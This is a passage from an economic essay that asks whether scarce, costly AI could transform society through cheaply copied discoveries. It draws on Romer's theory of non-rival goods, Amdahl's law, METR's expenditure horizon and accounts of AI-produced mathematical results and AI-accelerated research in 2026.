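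Dividing these bills by the hours the agents ran gives a misleading hourly wage. In October the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, and $2,400 divided by 46 is roughly $53 an hour. In August the research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the same calculation gives about $24 an hour. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI labor was cheap enough to meet the Future Fund's definition in August but too expensive by October, even though OpenAI's agents were completing a growing share of their tasks that year.

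Part of the problem is that the division combines the median researcher's dollar figures with mean hours, which heavy users pull upward. Researchers at the 90th percentile already used more than $7,000 a day in August, according to OpenAI, and Udinmwen mentions bills of up to $23,000. Mean spending is therefore probably well above the median, and the list price of an hour of agent time is probably well above the result of the division.

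Even if the hourly price of running an agent were correct, it would not be the price of an hour of human-equivalent work, because running time doesn't measure how much useful work the agent does. An agent might do a day's human work in ten minutes or spend all night on an idea that fails. OpenAI also probably pays less than list price to run its own models.

The bill also excludes human labor. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI pays for the agents on top of its researchers' salaries, and the researchers choose which tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is good evidence that agents are valuable to the people who direct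 them, but not that agents could do the job without them.

A better measure would compare agents and people on the same work with the same total budget. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and agents would make equal progress on a problem. Agents would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget includes computation for experiments as well as people's wages or the agents' tokens.

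METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to speed up training by 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six long agent attempts that started from a recent record. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no improvements beyond statistical noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real ones. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000 across all the models.

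Experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the expense. METR thought its setup was probably wasteful, but didn't expect a more efficient one to change the horizons dramatically. The human side of the comparison is weaker because it depends mainly on two people's recollections. The comparison also covered only one problem, used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and didn't test people and agents working together.

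The result still suggests that AI labor has no single hourly price. Even if agents are cheaper than people for the first $1,000 of work, spending $2,000 may not get an employer twice as much. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but more money doesn't help it reach the rest.

In 2026, AI is much cheaper than people for many short tasks, but people still do much of the longer work, even in AI research. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's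 own ratings. Growth that fast could soon make these figures obsolete, but definitions with a cost condition require AI to do nearly everything at an affordable price, and agents currently need the most attempts and supervision for the work that remains.

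## Scarce AI whose discoveries are cheap to copy

When the Future Fund announced its prizes, one reader suggested that the hardware for AGI might stay expensive. AGI might then stay rare, and people might reserve it for very important jobs in which human error would do too much harm. Simpler, cheaper tools would do everything else. The reader asked whether the fund cared about when the first AGI would arrive or when AGI would become common and cheap.

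Whether an AI must be cheap to count as transformative can change a forecast by many years. Suppose an AI that can do first-rate research arrives in 2032 and costs $10,000 an hour. It would reach the Future Fund's price of $25 an hour by about 2037 if its cost halved every seven months, or by about 2049 if its cost halved every two years. But if a few such machines could transform society through their discoveries, the transformation could begin in 2032.

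In the discovery route, a small amount of AI changes society through findings that other people can copy and use. This depends on people being able to copy a finding without repeating the work that produced it.

### Why a discovery can spread further than its discoverer

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer calls a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if one person's use in no way limits another's. An hour of a plumber's time is rival, while a design is non-rival because, once somebody has paid to create it, any number of factories can follow it without paying for its creation again. Romer's other examples include scientific laws, software and mathematical results. He grants that copying a design costs something, since someone has to run the photocopier, but this is trivial compared with the cost of creating it.

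He contrasts a design with the ability to add. A person who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI's abilities fall in between. A trained model is software, so its owner can copy it for almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on, and a chip being used for one problem can't be used for another at the same time. AI labor is therefore rival even though the model is not.

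Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also spent twice as long on the design and developed a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage from twice the inputs.

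If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm would never recover what it spent on the design. Romer therefore separates rivalry from excludability, which is the owner's ability to keep others from using a good. Patents and encryption can make a non-rival good excludable, so a discovery that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to buy. Romer thinks private firms do research because they can keep at least part of the benefit.

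### The average cost of a discovery

If a discovery costs *C* to make and each use of it costs *c*, then *n* uses cost *C* + *nc* in total. The average cost of a use is:

*C*/*n* + *c*

Take the AI that costs $10,000 an hour, and suppose it needs 100,000 hours to design a new medicine. The discovery costs $1 billion. If it costs another $20 to make and deliver the medicine to each patient, the averages are:

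| People who use the medicine | Discovery cost per person | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,020 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $10,020 |
| 10 million | $100 | $120 |
| 100 million | $10 | $30 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $21 |

With 100 million users, the AI's work costs $10 a person. An AI 400 times cheaper, at $25 an hour, would cut this to 2.5 cents, but the average total cost per patient would fall by only a third, from $30 to about $20.

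Childcare is different because each child needs care every day, and one day's care can't be reused the next. Almost all of the cost is in *c*, which here is the AI's hourly price. At $10,000 an hour, 2,000 hours of care a year would cost $20 million per child, however many families signed up. At $25 an hour, it would cost $50,000. The same AI that could supply a cheap medicine to 100 million people would be too expensive for childcare until its price fell.

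Failed attempts raise the cost of a discovery, just as they raise the cost of an agent's everyday tasks. If only one in twenty billion-dollar projects leads to a medicine, each successful medicine costs $20 billion on average, or $200 per person if 100 million people use it. That could still be a good price for treating a serious disease, but it would be too high for hay fever.

A discovery can have a low average cost per use and still be unimportant. If it costs *C* to make and *c* to supply for each of *n* uses, and each use is worth *v*, the total gain is *n*(*v* − *c*) − *C*. A medicine that costs $1 billion to develop and $20 per patient to supply, and is worth $100 to each patient, breaks even at 12.5 million patients. To transform a society, a discovery has to be cheap to copy and either enormously valuable to a few people or quite valuable to a great many.

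### What to solve once and what to do every time

Most jobs contain some of both kinds of work:

| Activity | Solve once | Do every time |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Design the vaccine | Make and inject each dose |
| Housing | Find a better building method | Lay the foundations of each house |
| Childcare | Work out which toys are dangerous | Watch the child |
| Weather forecasting | Develop the forecasting method | Make a new forecast every few hours |
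| Medical diagnosis | Discover a test for a disease | Examine each patient |
| Teaching | Write the lessons and exercises | Respond to each pupil |

Work that has to be repeated can still suit a scarce AI if enough people share each result. Weather forecasts go out of date within days, but a single forecast can serve millions of people before then. If an AI spent ten hours on each forecast at $10,000 an hour, a forecast used by ten million people would cost one cent per person.

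Medical diagnosis is harder to classify. Every patient is a new case, so an AI that examined patients one at a time would face the same costs as the AI babysitter. But patients also resemble one another, and doctors can use the same reliable blood test on everyone who might have a disease. A scarce AI could search for such tests and leave the examinations to doctors and nurses. It could also examine the few patients no doctor can diagnose, but that would help only those patients unless somebody published a lesson that applied to others.

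Teaching divides in a similar way, because a course can be copied for every pupil but individual help can't. If the $10,000-an-hour AI spent 1,000 hours writing a superb course on fractions, the course would cost $10 million, or 20 cents each for 50 million pupils. Using the AI to tutor each pupil during practice would be too expensive. Romer's point about the ability to add still applies, because each pupil has to learn fractions from the beginning.

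The expensive AI might, however, design a cheap one to do work that has to be repeated each time, such as tutoring. A tutoring program that runs for a few cents an hour is itself a discovery, and so is a more efficient chip or a better way of training models. Any of these could make it affordable to use AI for such work. A definition that requires cheap AI and one that requires only important discoveries could then describe two stages of the same development.

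### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses the term PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA covers research in general, so it is broader than his 2016 scientist alternative.

PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky suggests that developers might train some AIs to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge the results, and others to manage the rest. He doesn't expect anyone to plan the whole arrangement. Different companies could build systems for their own commercial reasons until the systems could together do everything in research that had previously required a person. None of this requires AGI, and he introduced PASTA partly to avoid arguments about what AGI means.

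His case for explosive progress begins with the scarcity of human minds. Computers already help with innovation, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. They could also look for ways to make more and better PASTA systems, which would have more ideas, including about how to make PASTA.

His definition of PASTA doesn't mention price, so the earliest systems could be very scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 of them, and the systems find a way to halve the computation each one needs. The same chips can then run 200. Ten such improvements would allow 102,400. If each improvement took a month, AI researchers would go from scarce to plentiful in less than a year, and it would hardly matter which of the two stages a forecaster tried to date. If each took three years because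 the easy savings came first, the change would take 30 years and the choice would matter a great deal.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later identified full automation as the weakest part of his argument, since AI might automate only 99% of what progress in science and technology requires. If the remaining 1% took people as long as before and had to happen in sequence with the rest, research could go at most 100 times faster, even if the AI did its share instantly. If AI automated 90%, the limit would be ten times. So the "all" in PASTA's definition is very demanding, and AI that falls well short of it could still make research many times faster.

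### Where to use scarce expertise

If there are only enough chips for a few expert machines, somebody has to choose which problems they work on. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a manager who makes this kind of choice. The manager has plenty of routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and a few geniuses, who create new knowledge. In medicine, the routine worker might be a resident working through a standard list of possible diagnoses, and the genius would be a specialist who diagnoses unusual cases.

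The model places questions along a line. Everybody knows the answer to the question in the middle, and that answer helps less with questions further away. A routine worker's answer to a question at distance *d* is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *q* is the distance at which guessing becomes too unreliable to be useful. Beyond *q*, routine workers don't answer. A genius can answer anything exactly, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the net value is 1 − η*d*², where η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge.

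With *q* = 0.3 and η = 2, the values are:

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The manager gains most by sending the genius to the edge of what routine workers can handle. On easier questions, the genius replaces someone who was already doing fairly well. On harder ones, the effort eats up more of the value. (If new knowledge is costly enough, with η above 1/(2*q*²), the best place for a genius moves inside the edge, to questions that routine workers can answer but answer poorly.)

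The scarce geniuses in the model are human. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI geniuses will be effectively unlimited, following Dario Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a data center". AI then eventually takes over all the routine work if its cost parameter is at most 1/*q*². With *q* = 0.3 that limit is about 11, so AI could be five times as inefficient as the human geniuses in the table and still displace every routine worker. Scarce AI would leave most of those workers in their jobs. The rule for placing scarce geniuses depends on how few there are, not on whether they are human, so it should apply to scarce AI as well.

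The model also leaves out copying. It treats a genius's answer as short-lived knowledge that serves one question, which fits a consultant better than an inventor. If 1,000 people share the same question and can all use one answer, the genius still makes the effort only once, so the total value is 1,000 − η*d*². In the example above, this comes to 999.8 at a distance of 0.3 and 999.5 at 0.5. The extra difficulty hardly matters, so the manager should choose mainly by how many people share the question. A scarce AI should therefore work just past the limit of ordinary expertise if nobody can copy its answers, but if anyone can copy them, it should often take on much harder problems, so long as enough people need them solved.

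### Two mathematical discoveries of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of mathematics' most famous problems with an AI that nobody outside the company could use. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it by far the most important proof an AI had found by then.

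About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and had a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. They succeeded partly by reusing a discovery. A team of nearly 100 agents had solved a related question in about 50 hours, in which the fluid has no viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the result to build on.

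OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

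This AI was expensive, and therefore scarce, mainly because the effort needed so many agents, unlike a machine that costs $10,000 an hour. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours at about $7 each. The true hourly cost is probably higher, because some agents started late and the estimate counts only the tokens they wrote, not those they read. Like the hourly figures for OpenAI's research agents, it is a price for running time, not for human-equivalent work. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the effort a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but added that running costs tend to fall.

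Copying the result costs almost nothing. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify that version. Anyone can download it and run the check without paying for 10,000 agents or trusting OpenAI. If 10,000 mathematicians use the proof, its discovery will have cost about $650 for each of them, though the time most of them spend trying to understand it will be worth far more than that.

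Even news that a solution exists can be valuable. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It later connected the rumor to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem with extensive help from AI. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the pair entered into the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, but can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Willison wonders whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists will now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first. If so, discoverers may find it harder to keep an advance to themselves long enough to profit from it.

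The other discovery concerns linear programming, the problem of minimizing a total such as cost, or maximizing one such as profit, within a set of limits. An airline might use it to assign aircraft to routes. Mathematicians have long had methods that are guaranteed to be reasonably fast, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the guaranteed number of steps grows with the number of digits in the data. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. OpenAI released one on November 24, 2026, among the freely available papers that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

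Neither discovery has transformed society. For Navier–Stokes, this is because the people who use the equations didn't need the answer. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result doesn't affect the practical uses of the equations, since engineers had already found ways to cope with how hard they are to solve. In the formula, *c* is close to zero, but *v* is also close to zero for almost everyone except mathematicians.

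The linear programming algorithm looks more useful, because businesses solve such problems every day, but it may not save them much time. Their existing software already works well on most of these problems, and a guarantee about the worst case doesn't make a typical case faster. The algorithm was also less than two weeks old in early December 2026, which is too soon to judge its usefulness. Another result from the same release disproves a conjecture about the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The proof constructs many-sided shapes, the smallest of which has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Huiberts considers the result's practical relevance limited, partly because real software doesn't work the way the conjecture assumes.

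Some of the mathematical results that OpenAI had released by early October sound more practical. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of 188 of these free papers, lists a method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in roughly *n*^2.25 steps, where *n* is the number of rows. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³. For grids with 10,000 rows, the new method would need about a thousandth as many steps for one of the most common calculations in computing. But these formulas leave out a constant multiplier, and for the fastest earlier methods this multiplier was so large that nobody used them. A free copy of such a method is worth little until someone finds a practical version.

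These cases support one part of the argument for the discovery route. An AI that very few people can use has made discoveries that mathematicians had sought for decades, and anyone can download them. The cases are much weaker evidence that scarce AI can make discoveries that, once copied, would have effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. Proofs suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check them within hours and no one has to build anything.

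The lack of economic effects is also only weak evidence against the discovery route. OpenAI chose the Millennium problems to test its new model, and a company trying to change the economy would have picked different ones. Useful consequences can also take a long time to appear, so their absence early on doesn't show that a discovery is useless. Romer points out that academic research produced the basic understanding of electromagnetism, and that private firms seeking a profit later developed magnetic tape and home video recorders.

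## Whether discoveries alone could transform an economy

The argument that scarce AI could transform an economy through its discoveries has four premises:

1. A small amount of AI can make the key discoveries.
2. Other people can copy the discoveries cheaply.
3. People can put the discoveries to use without more of the scarce AI.
4. The total effect of the discoveries is as large as that of the industrial revolution.

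The argument fails if any one of its assumptions is false. The Navier–Stokes proof is easy to copy, and people can use it without OpenAI's agents, but it has had almost no effect on the economy. An AI that designed a separate drug for each patient's tumor could have a much larger effect. But if each new patient took another hundred hours of the AI's time, the AI would have to become cheap to run before it could help many people.

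### Experiments and harder ideas

Mathematicians can make discoveries by thinking alone, but most scientists also need experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett looked at 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do six of them, including writing papers and applying for grants, by reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five tasks that the survey ranks as most important. The other four include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials.

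Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, Erdil and Barnett counted standardizing drug dosages as pure reasoning but didn't count planning a study. They also asked whether AI could take over research completely, which the discovery route doesn't require. A scarce AI could plan the experiments and leave the laboratory work to human technicians, who are plentiful and cost far less. The AI would still have to wait for the technicians and for the cells or crops they were testing.

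Nobody knows how many experiments a very capable AI would need. Better judgment would let it skip those that were bound to fail or whose questions earlier data had already answered. But if a new drug damages the liver in one patient out of 5,000, finding that out may require giving the drug to thousands of people.

Even the thinking behind discoveries may require more AI than the argument assumes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at a steady rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti build this finding into a model of economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their formula, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock. Each time the stock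 doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

This is a serious problem for scarce AI. The world already has around nine million researchers, so a hundred machines that each did the work of a hundred people would add only about 0.1% to the research workforce. Such machines would have to be better than human researchers and find what millions of them had missed. OpenAI's agents did that in mathematics, but AI has no comparable record yet in any experimental science.

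### From the laboratory to everyday use

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. An AI that designed it in a second would have saved two days out of eleven months, because most of the time went into testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it.

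Clinical trials normally take several years, and roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter them fail. AI could help by choosing better candidates. But to learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to wait five years or trust an earlier sign, such as lower blood pressure. Trials mainly delay the benefits of a discovery. They don't make it much harder to copy, since their cost is part of the one-time cost of the discovery.

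Factories also take time and money to build. Suppose an AI published a free design for a power plant that made electricity at a tenth of today's price. The world would still need steel and construction crews to build the plants. If it built 350 gigawatts of them a year, it would take ten years to replace the current electricity supply, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts.

Written instructions often leave out tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. An AI could perhaps watch each team through a camera and correct its mistakes, but every new team would then need some of the scarce AI's time, and the third premise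 would be false.

Regulation can delay a discovery or keep people from using it. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, although they still worked. Governments can also move quickly when they see a large enough benefit, as they did with the Covid vaccines. And one permissive country is enough for people to start using a discovery.

Software avoids many of these obstacles because a better algorithm can reach millions of users in an update. Transformation through discoveries alone is therefore most plausible when the discoveries are software that runs on existing computers. For most physical technologies it still seems possible, but it would probably take much longer than the AI takes to make the discovery.

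### Bottlenecks and weak links

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and 50 running experiments. AI that thinks instantly cuts this to 50 days, so a laboratory finishes twice as many projects a year. Making the AI smarter doesn't speed up the project further unless it shortens the experiments.

More generally, suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a process *k* times. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) for the unchanged part plus *s*/*k* for the rest. The process as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of:

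1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It produces these overall speed-ups:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but a good scientist may change the plan. If an AI reasoned well enough to drop half the experiments, the project would take 25 days instead of 50. The laboratory could also run several projects at once, which would increase its output without making any single project faster.

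Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones, or weak links, limit the total. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

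(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/(1 − *s*), the same as Amdahl's law gives for work that becomes instant. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at this elasticity, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. How much the economy would gain if AI did this work for nothing depends enormously on the elasticity:

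| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.38 times |
| 1 | Unlimited |

They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which the gain is less than 20%. That estimate leaves out what the replaced office workers would do next. If all of them could move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. That is still far smaller than the gain from the industrial revolution. By the figures Muehlhauser used, output per person rose more than 30-fold between 1800 and 2000. Even if 95% of all tasks became free, output would rise 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than fourfold at 0.3.

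The past half-century of computing is an example. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that a computer can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

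However, the simple formula is a poor guide to research. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research, or roughly 3% of the economy, so the formula implies that making it free would raise output by only a few percent. But the formula ignores that ideas accumulate and that people can keep using this year's ideas for decades.

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets machines take over the production of ideas as well as goods. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines can do every task. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the date is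 best read as the point where the model breaks down.

These forecasts are sensitive to uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly past automation had happened by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving its answers cuts the minimum yearly advantage of machines over people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor (2026) considers the fastest scenario's growth of 13% by 2040 too low and expects at least 30%, largely because automation could happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links is the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ so much.

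Weak links are less of a problem for AI that makes discoveries than for AI that only does some jobs faster, because a discovery can remove a bottleneck. The polio vaccine, for example, made most of the work of nursing patients in iron lungs unnecessary. A manager with only a few expert machines would have good reason to use them on problems like polio. But a transformation would require such discoveries across most of the economy, and it is hard to imagine one that makes childcare or teaching unnecessary.

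### Research or broad automation

Erdil and Barnett think most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work rather than from research. They start with what caused American growth between 1988 and 2022:

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Output per hour of work | 1.9% |
| Part due to total factor productivity | 0.8% |
| Part due to private research | 0.2% |
| Part due to private and public research together | 0.4% |

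Total factor productivity is the part of growth that more labor and capital can't explain. By these estimates, research accounted for half of it but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth came from workers having more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge also contributed.

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and it spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. They conclude that if an AI can do any job, its owners will earn more by using it across the economy than by using it only for research.

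Growth accounting probably understates the contribution of research. When a company replaces its typewriters with computers, growth accounting counts much of the benefit as capital, even though the company couldn't have bought computers if researchers hadn't invented them. In standard growth theory, higher productivity also leads companies to invest more. If labor's share of income is 0.6, crediting research with this extra investment raises its contribution from 0.4 points to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. That is 35% of the growth in output per hour instead of a fifth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the growth in business productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had never taken over any new tasks. This fits Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation, although that automation also depended on people inventing the machines.

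Erdil and Barnett concede that AI able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If growth were 5% a year instead of 2%, people would be 1.8 times as rich after 20 years as they would otherwise have been, and 18 times as rich after a century. Discoveries alone could therefore transform an economy if the extra growth lasted, even if broad automation were worth more.

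Whether it would last depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Erdil and Barnett's comparison with labor implies that 1% more research raises output by about 0.12%. They calculate a figure of about 0.3% from Bloom and colleagues' estimates, which attribute all growth in total factor productivity to research, an assumption they consider unsupported. Extending both figures to much larger increases gives these eventual effects:

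| Increase in research | Output, if 1% more research adds 0.12% | Output, if 1% more research adds 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 100,000 times | 4.0 times | 32 times |

No country has ever increased its research a thousandfold, so this extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Taken at face value, even the table's more generous figure suggests that matching the rise since 1800 would take about 100,000 times as much research. A few AIs could not supply that unless they were extraordinarily good at research.

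Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI won't automate science first and everything else later, because by the time it could do all of a researcher's job, including laboratory work and coordination with colleagues, it could do most other jobs too. AI's discoveries in mathematics in 2026 are a partial counterexample. They were major and came before AI had taken over most office work, but mathematics needs no laboratory.

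### If the first discovery is cheaper AI

Scarcity might be brief because AI systems that do research could find ways to run more such systems on the same chips, and the larger group could find the next improvement sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe this process, which also appears in Karnofsky's account of PASTA. OpenAI also expects automated research to reduce the cost of advanced AI.

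Suppose an AI costs $10,000 an hour, and halving the computation it needs takes six months. Nine halvings would bring the price below $20. After each one, twice as many AIs can work on the next, but the next may also be harder. If each halving takes *f* times as much research as the last, it takes *f*/2 times as long:

| Research needed for each halving, compared with the last | Time for nine halvings |
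|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Just under 2 years |
| 2 times | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 37 years |

Progress accelerates until something else limits it if *f* is below 2, but if *f* is above 2 it slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. Erdil and Barnett say Epoch AI's earlier estimates for several kinds of software imply that acceleration would be about as likely as not if only researchers' effort mattered.

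Erdil and Barnett consider a runaway improvement in AI software unlikely, though they can't rule it out. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and both the computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on computing power. Nobody has a good estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use manufacturing as a guide, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. With that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited thinking would speed up AI research only about fivefold if thinking made up half its cost.

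Still, the price needs to fall only 400-fold, from $10,000 an hour to $25, and ordinary progress would eventually achieve that. The reply can work without an explosion, provided AI speeds up research into cheaper AI enough to keep the expensive period short.

### AI research in late 2026

OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. The Rundown AI points out that researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so they may have become better at choosing what to delegate. The 46% is the share of certain delegated tasks that agents completed. It doesn't measure how much of a research project those tasks make up, so it can't be put into Amdahl's law to conclude that research had nearly doubled in speed.

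Other evidence from OpenAI suggests where the bottlenecks are. Up to August, high-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgment. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to become a tighter limit.

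The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

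Under Amdahl's law, AI can double the speed of work without doing the whole job, either by making half of the work instant or by doing two thirds of it four times as fast. But the index behind METR's estimate of a doubling covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

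Google DeepMind seemed to contradict itself on the same question. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and credited an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

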